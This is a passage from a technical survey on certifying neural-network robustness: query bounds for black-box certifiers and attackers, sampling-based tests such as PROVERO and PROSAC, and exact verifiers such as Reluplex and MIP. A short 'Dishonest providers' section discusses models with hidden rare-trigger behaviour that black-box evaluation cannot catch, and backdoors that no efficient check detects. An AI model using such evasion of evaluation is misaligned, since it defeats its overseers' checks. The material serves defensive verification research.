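The number of points to query depends heavily on the dimension d and the shape of the perturbation set. An l1 ball has 2d corners, so an image with 3,072 coordinates takes 6,145 queries, including the one at the input. An l-infinity ball is a cube with 2^d corners, which is more than a million when d is 20.

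For l2 balls, the polygon becomes a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The number of vertices again grows exponentially. In every direction from the centre, the polytope needs a vertex at an angle of at most θ, where cos θ = 1/(1 + γ), because otherwise part of the unit ball would stick out. Each vertex serves at most a share ½·(sin θ)^(d−1) of all directions, so

number of vertices ≥ 2/(sin θ)^(d−1).

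For γ = 0.1, sin θ is about 0.417. Ten coordinates then require more than 5,000 vertices, and a hundred require more than 10³⁷.

These numbers apply to this method and are not a lower bound on certification in general. The method chooses its query points without using earlier answers and starts afresh at each input. A linear classifier has only d + 1 parameters, which are the same for all the sampled inputs, so a certifier that adapts its queries can learn the boundary once and then compute each input's distance to it.

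For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) gives an algorithm that finds the unit-length weight vector to within τ using about d·log(1/τ) queries. If the sampled inputs lie within distance R of the origin, setting τ = γ/(2R) determines each input's distance from the boundary to within γ/2. This is precise enough to tell radius 1 from 1 + γ, and the number of queries grows only linearly with d.

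Adaptive queries also help with cubes. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) cites an algorithm by Hopkins and colleagues that determines a linear classifier's labels on n given points in d dimensions with about d·log²d·log n queries, if it can also query other points. The cubes around 738 inputs with 20 coordinates have 774 million corners in total. For these corners, the bound is about 11,000 queries, up to a constant factor, because it grows with the logarithm of n.

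It is less clear whether adaptive queries can help as much with other classifiers. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) describes the theory of learning from freely chosen queries as significantly less developed than the theory of choosing from a given pool, especially for infinite and nonlinear classes. Neural networks are an infinite, nonlinear class.

### Single points and narrow spikes

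Even tolerant certification fails for some very simple classes. Ashtiani and colleagues consider classifiers that return label 1 at a single point p of the plane and label 0 everywhere else. This class is about as simple as possible by the usual measure of complexity, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class's members can label in every possible way. Here it is 1, because any single point can get either label, but no classifier in the class gives label 1 to two points.

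Suppose all the data is at the origin with true label 0, and the certifier receives label 0 for every query. The point p, the only point the classifier does not label 0, may be somewhere in the unit disc that the certifier did not query, which makes the robust loss 1 at both radii. It may also be outside the larger disc, which makes the robust loss 0 at both. The certifier receives the same answers in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. A wider tolerance does not help. Randomness does not help either, because a finite number of queries hits a randomly placed p with probability 0.

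Real classifiers don't usually single out one mathematical point, but a small neural network can come arbitrarily close. Consider the score

r − |x₁ − p₁| − … − |x_d − p_d|,

with label 1 if the score is at least 0. A network with one hidden layer of 2d ReLU nodes computes this exactly, since |a| is the sum of ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a). It returns label 1 only within l1 distance r of p. For any fixed budget of queries, we can make r so small that the certifier almost certainly misses a randomly placed region. No certifier with a fixed budget therefore works for all networks of this size, with or without tolerance.

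Setting a minimum size for such regions would make certification possible, but it would take too many queries to be practical. Suppose the regions are balls in d coordinates, each at least a tenth as wide as the perturbation set. Each query that returns label 0 rules out at most a fraction 10^(−d) of the possible centres, so ruling out all of them takes at least 10^d queries, or ten billion when d = 10.

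### Witness sets

Ashtiani and colleagues define a witness set for an input x as a set of points whose labels determine whether x is in the margin area, for every classifier in the class. For half-planes and l1 diamonds, the input and the four corners of the diamond around it form a witness set. If every input has a witness set of at most k points, a certifier can choose its queries in advance and needs at most k per sampled input.

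They also give a condition under which finite witness sets exist. Each classifier in the class gives label 1 to some part of the perturbation set, possibly none of it. Take all the non-empty parts that arise in this way and look for the smallest ones, meaning those that contain no other. If there are finitely many, and every non-empty part contains one of them, choose a point from each. A classifier then returns label 1 somewhere in the perturbation set exactly when it returns label 1 at a chosen point. Doing the same for label 0 and adding x itself gives a witness set. (The theorem mentions only the finite number of smallest parts, but its proof also uses the fact that every other part contains one.)

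The negative cases violate this condition because they have infinitely many smallest parts. When the perturbation set is a disc, a half-plane can touch it at any single point of its boundary circle, and each of these points is a smallest part. For single-point classifiers, every point in the disc is a smallest part by itself.

### Classes with more structure

A certifier with adaptive queries can sometimes succeed without a small witness set if the class has enough structure. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang, 2010) studies attackers who want to evade a detector, such as a spam filter, with the smallest possible change to their input. It assumes that the inputs with one of the two labels form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. For l1 distance, its algorithms find a change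 as close to the smallest as the attacker likes without reconstructing the boundary, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the dimension.

Such an attack also gives a tolerant certificate if the label-altering change it finds is at most 1 + γ times as large as the smallest one. If the size of the change it finds exceeds 1 + γ, then no change of size 1 or less alters the label. Otherwise, the input is not robust at radius 1 + γ. This does not contradict the impossibility result, even though single points are convex sets, because the attacker starts with a known input of each label, which for a single-point classifier would mean already knowing p.

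Label queries can certify robustness exactly for monotone classifiers on discrete inputs. In a monotone classifier, raising a feature never changes the label from 1 to 0. In a monotone loan model, for example, a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds the nearest input with a different label, measuring distance by the number of features changed. If that distance is Δ, changing any Δ − 1 features leaves the label the same.

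Trying every combination of up to three changes among 1,000 binary features would take about 167 million queries. The algorithm instead uses S^O(Δ)·log d queries for d features. The sensitivity S is the largest number of features that can each flip the label on their own at a single input, and is often much smaller than d. The paper also proves that every algorithm needs at least S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d) queries on some monotone classifiers, so the algorithm can't be improved much.

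The algorithm explores a decision tree that computes the same function as the classifier, but builds only the branches it needs. The input follows one path down the tree, and every input that agrees with it on the features along that path has the same label, so any single change that flips the label must alter a feature on the path. If no single change flips the label, the algorithm repeats the search from each altered input. The number of candidates depends on the depth of the tree, which is at most polynomial in S, and not on the total number of features.

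*The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022), a companion paper by the same group (Blanc, Koch and colleagues), uses "certificate" in a different sense, to mean a set of k features that fixes the label however the other features change. This is also a robustness guarantee, with a perturbation set that allows any change outside the k features. For monotone functions of n bits, the paper's algorithm finds such a set with about k⁸·log n queries, and *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) reports that Gupta and Manoj later reached the optimal number. Without monotonicity, any algorithm needs at least on the order of 2^k queries. Even with full knowledge of the function, checking a proposed certificate is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

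### What an efficient attacker implies about learning

A certifier only has to find out which inputs are vulnerable, while an attacker also has to produce the adversarial examples. Ashtiani and colleagues call an attacker perfect if, given any set of inputs, it returns an adversarial example for every input that has one. For half-planes and l1 diamonds, querying each input and the corners of the diamond around it is a perfect attack. If a perfect attacker chooses all its queries before seeing any labels, those queries form a witness set.

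Their main theorem about attackers concerns learning. It assumes that:

- a perfect attacker exists whose number of queries grows at most linearly with the number of inputs;
- the attacker queries only members of the inputs' perturbation sets;
- some classifier in the class has a robust loss of zero;
- the class is properly compressible, which means that from any n examples labelled by a member of the class, one can select about VC·log n examples that are enough to reconstruct a member that labels all n correctly (VC is the VC dimension).

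Under these assumptions, about t·log²t labelled examples, where t = VC/η², are enough for a learner to find a classifier in the class with robust loss at most η. This is close to the number ordinary learning requires. The best general method for robust learning (Montasser et al., 2019) may need exponentially many examples in the VC dimension.

The proof adds the attacker's queries to the training set, which enlarges it by only a constant factor. If two classifiers agree on every training input and query, the attacker receives the same answers from both and returns the same adversarial examples. Because the attacker is perfect, the two classifiers must be robust at the same training inputs. The learner therefore only has to fit labels on the larger set, as in ordinary learning. To show that the result carries over to new data, the proof compresses the larger set and replaces each selected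 query with the training input it came from, plus a few bits to identify the query. A classifier that can be reconstructed from so little information is unlikely to have fitted a large sample by luck.

Many natural classes are known to be properly compressible, but it is an open question whether every class of finite VC dimension is. The assumption of a perfect attacker is more restrictive. Ashtiani and colleagues note that, under the other assumptions, if robust learning needs many examples, then no such attacker exists. They infer that the difficulty of robust learning may not matter against attackers who make few queries. But the theorem does not rule out an attacker who succeeds on 90% of vulnerable inputs, which would still be dangerous.

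### Lower bounds on attack queries

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, study an attacker who knows the data distribution, the true labels and the training algorithm, and has unlimited computing power, but does not know the training set. After q label queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for altering every possible input. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as the best plan for someone who knows the classifier exactly.

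Their general lower bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans. Suppose that no single plan succeeds against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the plans together then succeed against at most a share 2^q·s, so an attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − κ needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

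If each plan works against at most one classifier in a million, an attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed 99% of the time. The bound is high when training could have produced many classifiers that each require a different attack.

Głuch and Urbanke apply this to data on two parallel line segments, one for each label. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives every input the label of the closest training example, so its boundary depends on how the examples are arranged locally. They prove that an attacker who wants to do a large enough fixed share of the possible damage needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If training instead produces a straight boundary between the segments, they expect the attacker to need only two binary searches, regardless of the number of examples, with each search finding one point on the boundary.

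Głuch and Urbanke also consider networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, trained to separate two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. In earlier experiments in 500 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network to an estimated error of about 10⁻²⁰, yet changes of length 0.18 to an input could make it fail on about half the data. Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker needs on the order of d queries in a simplified model, where the errors form a single cap on one of the spheres. They conjecture that the same holds for the real networks.

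Another of their theorems gives a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, and this bound increases with accuracy. It assumes that training produces a classifier that mislabels any given input in or near the data with probability at most C times the overall error rate. If C were 1, an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and an adversarial error of 1/2 would imply that an attacker needs at least 64 queries. That is few for such a low error rate, and an attacker with ordinary access to a classifier could easily make more.

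None of these bounds certifies a particular input, because the attacker in this model must finish querying before seeing the input to be altered. Someone who wants to change one label can make every query near that input, and may need far fewer. Głuch and Urbanke mention this alternative definition but do not analyse it. The bounds also do not apply if the training data leaks, because the attacker could then retrain the classifier (if training is deterministic) and plan the attack without any queries.

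### Tolerance in learning

Tolerance helps learning more than certification. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, compare a learner's robust loss at radius r with the lowest robust loss any classifier in the class achieves at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. They give two learning algorithms that work for every class of finite VC dimension v.

One of them follows the common practice of randomly perturbing the training inputs, training an ordinary classifier on them, and then labeling each new input by majority vote over nearby points. The number of examples it needs grows like v·(1 + 1/γ)^O(d)/η, where d is the doubling dimension, a measure of how many small balls it takes to cover a larger one. In ordinary space, d is proportional to the number of coordinates. The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the class has zero robust loss at the larger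 radius. The paper shows that this approach can fail without tolerance.

The other algorithm uses compression and needs about d·v·log(1 + 1/γ)/η² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. It does not assume that a perfect classifier exists. For γ = 0.1, the tolerance-dependent factor falls from 11^O(d) to log 11, or about 2.4. No comparable bound that is polynomial in the VC dimension was known for learning without tolerance.

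These results cover the single-point classifiers that no tolerant certifier can handle. A certifier has to judge the classifier it is given, including any isolated point hidden in it, but a learner chooses which classifier to return and can use a majority vote to smooth such points away. A user who can't certify a supplied classifier may therefore still be able to train a robust one, given enough labelled data.

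### Dishonest providers

Ashtiani and colleagues treat the provider as untrusted but not necessarily malicious. A malicious provider could break the promise that the classifier belongs to the stated class, and then every guarantee that depends on that promise would no longer hold. For example, it could claim to supply a linear classifier but add a narrow spike that avoids the corners of the perturbation sets.

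*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that behave differently only in a rare hidden context. If a random input triggers this behaviour with probability ε = 10⁻⁶, about three million random tests are needed, by the same arithmetic as the 300-input test. Choosing each query based on earlier answers may not help much. The paper's lower bound on the worst-case error of any adaptive evaluator is proportional to 1 − mε, where m is the number of queries, so 10,000 queries would reduce the bound by only 1% at this ε.

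All of these results count queries and ignore computing time. Limits on the checker's computing time help a dishonest provider further, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient check can detect the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

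## Statistical tests by random sampling

No fixed number of label queries can decide whether an arbitrary classifier is robust at a point, so the tests used on large networks certify something weaker. They run the network on random points and return a statement about a proportion or a probability, with a confidence level. The scope of that statement depends on whether the test sampled altered versions of one input, inputs from the user's data, or both.

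### The share of label-changing points around one input

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, present PROVERO, a tool that needs only black-box access. The user chooses a correctly classified input, a perturbation set and a threshold θ. Let p be the share of the perturbation set that receives a different label. PROVERO samples the set uniformly and answers Yes or No, with two promises:

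- if p is at most θ, the answer is Yes with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if p is above θ + η, the answer is No with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the share is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable, as in property testing, which Baluta and colleagues name as their approach. A Yes therefore certifies only that the share is at most θ + η. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, one of the settings they used on small networks, this bound is 0.11%.

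The obvious method is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the estimate with the threshold. By the bound that Baluta and colleagues use, this takes 12·ln(1/δ)/η² samples, or 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO tries easier questions first. Telling p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂ takes

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

samples, which is few when the gap is wide. The tool starts with one wide gap below θ, where a Yes settles the matter, and one above θ + η, where a No does. It halves the gaps after each undecided round and compares θ with θ + η directly only as a last resort. Each round gets a fraction of δ, so that the errors add up to at most δ. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and a true share of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples.

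The proof has a fairly harmless gap. It uses a Chernoff bound that holds only for deviations no larger than the mean, and the early rounds violate that condition. With θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first test above the threshold draws about 16 points and returns No if any of them has a different label. If p is exactly 0.001, this happens about 1.6% of the time, more than the 1% allowed by δ. A Yes relies on a different bound, which does hold, so the error can cause false alarms but not false certificates.

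Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and five for ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The largest had about 50 million hidden units. They used 100 images per network and several radii, which gave 36,971 cases after they removed misclassified images. PROVERO reached a Yes or No in more than 95% of them, within 10 minutes per case for MNIST and 33 minutes for ImageNet. ERAN, a tool that uses the weights to prove that no point in the set changes the label, timed out on all the ImageNet networks. On MNIST it was inconclusive for more than half the inputs at l-infinity radii above 0.05. But a proof from ERAN would establish a much stronger claim than a Yes from PROVERO. PROVERO's guarantee also allows each answer a 1% chance of being wrong, so about 370 wrong answers among the 36,971 would be consistent with it.

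The average number of samples was 80,424 on MNIST and, for the ImageNet network VGG16, 657,885 with θ = η = 0.001. Both are far below the baseline of 55 million, but that baseline uses many more samples than necessary. A single exact binomial test with the same two guarantees as the VGG16 runs needs only about 33,000. By the same reasoning as the 300-input test, a user who only wants to rule out a share above 0.2% at 99% confidence needs 2,301 samples with no label change. But a network with a share of 0.1% would fail this shorter test 90% of the time.

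### Few label-changing points, or none

A tiny share of label-changing points can still include one very close to the input. Take an l2 ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and suppose the boundary between two labels is flat and passes halfway between the centre and the edge. If the boundary is x₁ = 1/2, every point of the ball beyond it lies within √3/2 ≈ 0.866 of the point (1/2, 0, …, 0). The region beyond the boundary therefore fits inside a ball of radius 0.866, and its share of the volume is at most 0.866⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁹. The exact share is

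Random sampling can miss errors close to the input being tested. Suppose a classifier of 784-pixel images is tested at points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around an image, and it errs only where the displacement in one fixed direction exceeds r/2. The fraction of the ball where it errs is

∫ from 1/2 to 1 of (1 − t²)^391.5 dt ÷ ∫ from −1 to 1 of (1 − t²)^391.5 dt ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵¹,

so a million samples would almost certainly find no errors, even though some lie just over r/2 from the image.

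The probability that any of a trillion uniform samples lands in this region is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, but an attacker who heads straight for the boundary needs to move only half the radius. PROVERO would correctly return Yes at any threshold that is practical to test.

The share of an l-infinity ball that a boundary cuts off also depends on the boundary's direction. If the label depends on a single pixel, a boundary halfway to the edge cuts off 25% of the ball. If all 784 pixels count equally, a boundary halfway to the edge cuts off less than 10⁻¹³⁹ of the ball.

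Baluta and colleagues also propose adversarial hardness, the largest radius at which PROVERO still certifies a share below about 0.001. On 25 images per network, its average correlations with the radii at which two standard attacks succeeded were 0.86 and 0.84. The hardness can correlate well with these radii and still be far larger than the safe distance, as the flat boundary shows. In 784 dimensions, the share beyond a flat boundary reaches 0.001 only when the l2 radius is about nine times the distance to the boundary. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is about 125.

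An experiment in the PROVERO paper shows a similar gap. PixelDP, a network with built-in noise, certifies that no label change exists within some radius. At five times that radius, PROVERO still returned Yes with θ = η = 0.01, which allows up to 2% of the points to change the label.

According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ to within 10% by plain sampling takes about 10^(r+2) samples. The halfway boundary would need about 4 × 10⁵² samples, which is too many to draw in practice.

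Rare-event methods do better by moving towards the failure region in stages. They keep the sampled points whose scores are closest to a label change, draw new points near those, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth of the points, reaching a failure region with a share of 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ takes about 51 stages. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses an estimator of this kind on some of its sampled inputs, then fits a linear model to predict the risk at the others from their scores under random noise. These methods need numerical scores, not just labels. They also work much like an attack, since a run that reaches the failure region has found an adversarial example. Like any other failed attack, a run that doesn't reach it does not certify robustness.

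### Random faults

But not every user faces an attacker. Dust on a lens or electrical noise in a sensor is not chosen to change the classifier's label. If the disturbance is uniform in the ball, a network with a failure share of 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ will never fail in practice, and the user does not need a proof that no label-changing point exists. Baluta and colleagues point to proposals that safety standards for self-driving cars should specify low failure rates for the parts that interpret sensor data.

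*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that robustness to every perturbation can require arbitrarily many training examples. It shows that, for some classes of problems, robustness to all but a small share of perturbations, however small, takes no more examples than ordinary learning.

We think the reply is right if the disturbance is random and the failure share is small enough for how often the system runs. A camera system that classifies 30 frames a second, with fresh noise in each frame and a failure share of 0.1%, misclassifies a frame about every 33 seconds.

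*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, evaluating 229 networks on seven datasets. It measures probabilistic robustness, the average probability that a correctly classified input stays correctly classified under random noise. The table gives results for the ResNet-18 architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The two noise columns show probabilistic robustness multiplied by the accuracy without noise, so every column is a share of all test images. The noise is uniform in an l-infinity ball. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks.

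| Training | No noise | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0% |
| On uniformly noisy images | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0% |
| On adversarial examples | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

The first two networks handle mild noise well but have no resistance to the attacks. Training on noisy images raised probabilistic robustness at radius 0.03 from 97.6% to 99.1% without making the network any harder to attack. This is a reason not to compare networks by PROVERO's hardness measure, because one network can have a much smaller share of label-changing points than another and still be just as easy to attack.

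Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise. The table does not support this for mild noise. Their measure leaves out images that the network gets wrong before any noise is added, and adversarial training produces more of those. At radius 0.03, the network trained on noisy images is right 93.3% of the time and the adversarially trained one 83.5%, so a user who expects only mild random noise should prefer the first. The order reverses at radius 0.12.

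### Counting rare failures

The choice of confidence interval matters when failures are rare. The common textbook interval is the observed failure rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. This interval has zero width if no failure occurs, so ten samples without a failure would seem to prove that the failure rate is exactly zero. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the reliability of control policies under random noise, uses Clopper–Pearson intervals instead. These are calculated directly from the binomial distribution and are valid for any number of trials, provided the trials are independent and have the same failure probability.

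Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, also recommend exact binomial tests, but their main example does not show what they claim. In it, 2 of 30 samples fail and the permitted failure rate is 1%. The exact test gives no evidence that the rate is at most 1%. The Agresti–Coull interval, a common approximation, has a lower limit of 1.5%, which they count as wrongly accepting the network. But that limit is evidence that the rate exceeds 1%, so it counts against the network. An exact test for a rate above 1% gives the same result, because a rate of 1% would produce two or more failures in 30 samples only 3.6% of the time.

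They also propose tower robustness, the probability that the network is correct when both the input and the perturbation are random. It equals ordinary accuracy on data with noise added, and 738 trials, each with a fresh input and perturbation, are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. Few trials are needed because the measure averages over both inputs and perturbations, but this means a value of 99% could mean that every input fails under 1% of perturbations, or that 1% of inputs fail under all of them.

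### Risk under specified attacks

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses actual attacks instead of random noise. It tests one attack, with a fixed limit on the size of the change and a finite list of settings for parameters such as the number of steps. The risk for each setting is the probability that the network classifies a random input correctly but misclassifies it after the attack. The test is meant to certify that the risk is at most α for every setting on the list. If that is false, the test still certifies it with probability at most ζ.

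The procedure needs labelled inputs that nobody used for training:

1. Run the attack on all the inputs with one setting and count the successes.
2. Compute a p-value, which is small if so few successes would be unlikely with a risk above α.
3. Repeat for the other settings and certify the model if the largest p-value is at most ζ.

The test needs no correction for the number of settings, because if the model is unsafe, at least one setting has a risk above α, and the largest p-value is at least as large as that setting's. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. With these numbers, their formula certifies a model only if no setting succeeds on more than 80 images.

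Trying every setting is slow, so they use a search that models how the p-value varies across settings and picks promising ones to try next. Since the search may miss the worst setting, their theorem requires a stricter threshold than ζ. The theorem gives the reduction only up to a constant factor, so the user has no exact threshold to apply. In a check with 100 settings on ResNet-18, the search returned a higher p-value than trying all 100, so its result was more cautious in that check.

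One study tested nine image classifiers against four attacks, two of which use the classifier's weights. Vision transformers withstood the attacks better than ResNets, and larger models better than smaller ones. Adversarial training made models more robust but reduced their accuracy. The attacks that use the weights did more damage than the others, even with smaller changes to the image.

The certificate covers only the attack that was run. Athalye and colleagues showed that better-designed attacks could break many defences that had withstood earlier attacks, and a PROSAC certificate would not have revealed that weakness. The risk also leaves out inputs that the model misclassifies without an attack, so a model that is always wrong has a risk of zero. Adding the ordinary error rate fixes this, but the sum is only a lower bound on the robust loss. Feng and colleagues also point out that the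 test does not limit the chance of failing a safe model.

### Robustness as a function of confidence

The method of Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, comes closest to certifying robustness across a user's data. It uses the network's confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its own predicted label. For a confidence level κ and a radius ρ, the certified claim is that

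P(robustness radius < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε/p_min.

The algorithm draws a large sample of inputs, records the classifier's confidence on each, and uses an existing tool to measure each input's distance to the nearest label change. It certifies the claim for a pair (κ, ρ) if no sampled input has confidence at least κ and distance below ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the claims certified this way are true simultaneously, provided κ is low enough that one can infer from the sample that at least a fraction p_min of the data has confidence above κ. The user can then plot, for each confidence level, the smallest distance among sampled inputs with at least that confidence.

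The sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, the number of labels or the size of the network. Each input is mapped to a point in the plane, where the counterexamples to any pair (ρ, κ) fill a quadrant. These quadrants have VC dimension 2, and a standard theorem gives the number of random points needed to hit every quadrant whose probability is at least ε. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, Blohm and colleagues need 989,534 inputs. With p_min = 0.01, the certified share is then 1%. Covering all pairs at once takes about twenty times as many inputs as covering a single pair chosen in advance, which would take about 46,000.

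The meaning of the certificate depends on the tool that measures the distances. Projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the slope of the network's scores, can miss a closer label change, so the guarantee covers only what this attack finds. auto_LiRPA instead uses the network's weights to compute a distance that is provably safe. The guarantee then covers real robustness, though the distances may be too small. Blohm and colleagues used auto_LiRPA only on MNIST networks, with 31,635 inputs and a certified share of 5%. A run took about four hours for a network with about 1.7 million parameters.

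Blohm and colleagues made 230 runs on 40 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters, and compared each curve with 10,000 test images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs and inconsistent in 19, or about 8%, although δ was 1%. They suspect that some validation sets did not match the test data. After excluding two groups of runs for that reason, they count 5 failures in 180. The samples were also not independent draws. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have far fewer than 989,534 images, so the samples were validation images with Gaussian noise added.

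Reading a radius off the curve for one particular input is also risky. The guarantee at κ = 0.6 covers all inputs with confidence 0.6 or more. Most of these may have confidence above 0.99, and the failures could all be among those near 0.6. However, Blohm and colleagues show that the share of all inputs that fall below the curve is at most ε times the number of steps in it, which is 0.4% for a curve with 40 steps and ε = 0.0001. If an input has been attacked, the user sees only the confidence of the altered version, but the guarantee applies to the original.

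Guarantees like these, which hold for most inputs rather than every input, are attractive because they can require little computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a computationally intensive certificate for each input with a proxy that takes a single run of the network. The proxy is calibrated so that certification fails on no more than a chosen share of test inputs.

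### When the data change

A sampling test is enough if the disturbances are random, the test draws them from the distribution that occurs in use, and the user can accept the failure rate that the test allows. It is not enough if someone who gains from a failure can choose the inputs.

Measured robustness depends on the noise distribution, even for simple noise. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the standard ResNet-18 kept 47% of its correct labels under uniform noise of radius 0.12, but only 31% under Gaussian noise and 30% under Laplace noise with the same radius setting. A certificate for uniform noise would have overstated the classifier's robustness for a sensor with Gaussian or Laplace noise.

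Changes in the inputs themselves can be worse. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the test data and the data in deployment, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A margin area that makes up less than 1% of the test data can then make up nearly 1% + Λ of the deployment data. For the confidence-based method, Blohm and colleagues prove that the certified share rises from ε/p_min to

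(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ).

With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, a shift of Λ = 0.001 raises the certified share from 1% to 12%. At Λ = 0.005 the bound exceeds 100%, so the certificate guarantees nothing. The method is this sensitive because it allows the confident inputs to be as little as 1% of the data, and a small shift can replace a large part of such a small group. With p_min = 0.05 and ε = 0.0025, the certified share starts at 5%, which is a weaker guarantee, but the same shift raises it only to 7%.

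Users can rarely calculate Λ for data such as images, because that would require knowing both distributions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates as evidence for AI regulators, acknowledges that their reliability depends on how the samples are drawn. A hospital that buys a classifier tested on another hospital's patients can repeat the test on its own patients, and the 300-input test needs only a few hundred records. It would have to retest whenever its patients or scanners change.

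## Proofs computed from a network's weights

Sampling cannot rule out a label change that occurs in only a tiny share of the perturbation set. The network's weights determine its output at every point in the set, including points that nobody has queried, so a user with access to the weights can rule out such a change.

A classifier network computes one score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Suppose it returns label c at an input x₀. For each rival label k, let

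M(k) = the minimum of (score of c − score of k) over the perturbation set of x₀.

If every M(k) is positive, c has the highest score throughout the set and the network is robust at x₀. Li and colleagues use this form of the problem to classify certifiers. A certifier that computes the minima exactly is complete, while one that computes only lower bounds is sound but usually incomplete. An attack gives upper bounds, because the minimum cannot exceed the gap at any altered input the attack tries.

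Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, note that one can add a final layer that computes the gap, so that the network has a single output. The network is robust at x₀ if this output is positive on the whole perturbation set. The examples below follow this convention.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Each unit is either on, when it returns its weighted sum, or off, when it returns zero. If we fix the state of every unit, the output becomes a linear function a·x + b. Over all points within l-infinity distance ε of x₀, the minimum of such a function is

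a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|),

which is the calculation that gave the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) its l-infinity radius. But K units have up to 2^K combinations of states. The number that matters is usually smaller, because many units are stable, meaning that their sum keeps the same sign over the whole perturbation set. Only the unstable units have two possible states.

### Exact methods

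*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treats certification as a satisfiability problem. The solver searches the perturbation set for an input that changes the label, and if none exists, the network is robust. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Each ReLU unit is represented by two variables, its values before and after the ReLU. During the search, these variables can temporarily violate the ReLU relation and be repaired later. The solver splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing that unit five times.

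A small example from the paper shows how the repairs work. The network is relu(x) + relu(−x), and the solver checks whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. The solver raises the output to 0.5, which requires relu(x) to be 0.5, so the input to that unit must also be 0.5, and so must x. The input to the other unit becomes −0.5, and its output stays at 0. Every constraint now holds, and the solver has found x = 0.5 without splitting any unit.

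Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. For one of these networks, they checked robustness at five input points and five l-infinity radii. At one point, Reluplex proved robustness at radius 0.01 in six seconds but took about four hours at radius 0.1. At another, it found an adversarial example at radius 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025, so the largest radius at which the network is robust there lies between the two.

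They also describe a check that covers every input at once. It uses two copies of the network to determine whether two inputs within a given distance can have scores that differ by more than a stated amount. Because the check limits the change in scores rather than labels, the impossibility result for robustness at every input does not apply. But it doubles the number of units and has to cover the whole input space, and it worked only on small networks.

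Mixed-integer programming is the other main exact approach. It minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode an unstable unit as follows. Let s be the sum entering the unit, with s between l and u, and let y be the unit's output. The variable a is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

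y ≥ 0,  y ≥ s,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ s − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·a force y to be 0. If a = 1, the constraints y ≥ s and y ≤ s − l(1 − a) force y to equal s. The encoding is therefore exact, and general optimisation software can find the minimum. Stable units need no whole-number variable.

The ranges [l, u] have to be computed beforehand, and tight ranges save a lot of time. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with the wider range from −M to M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

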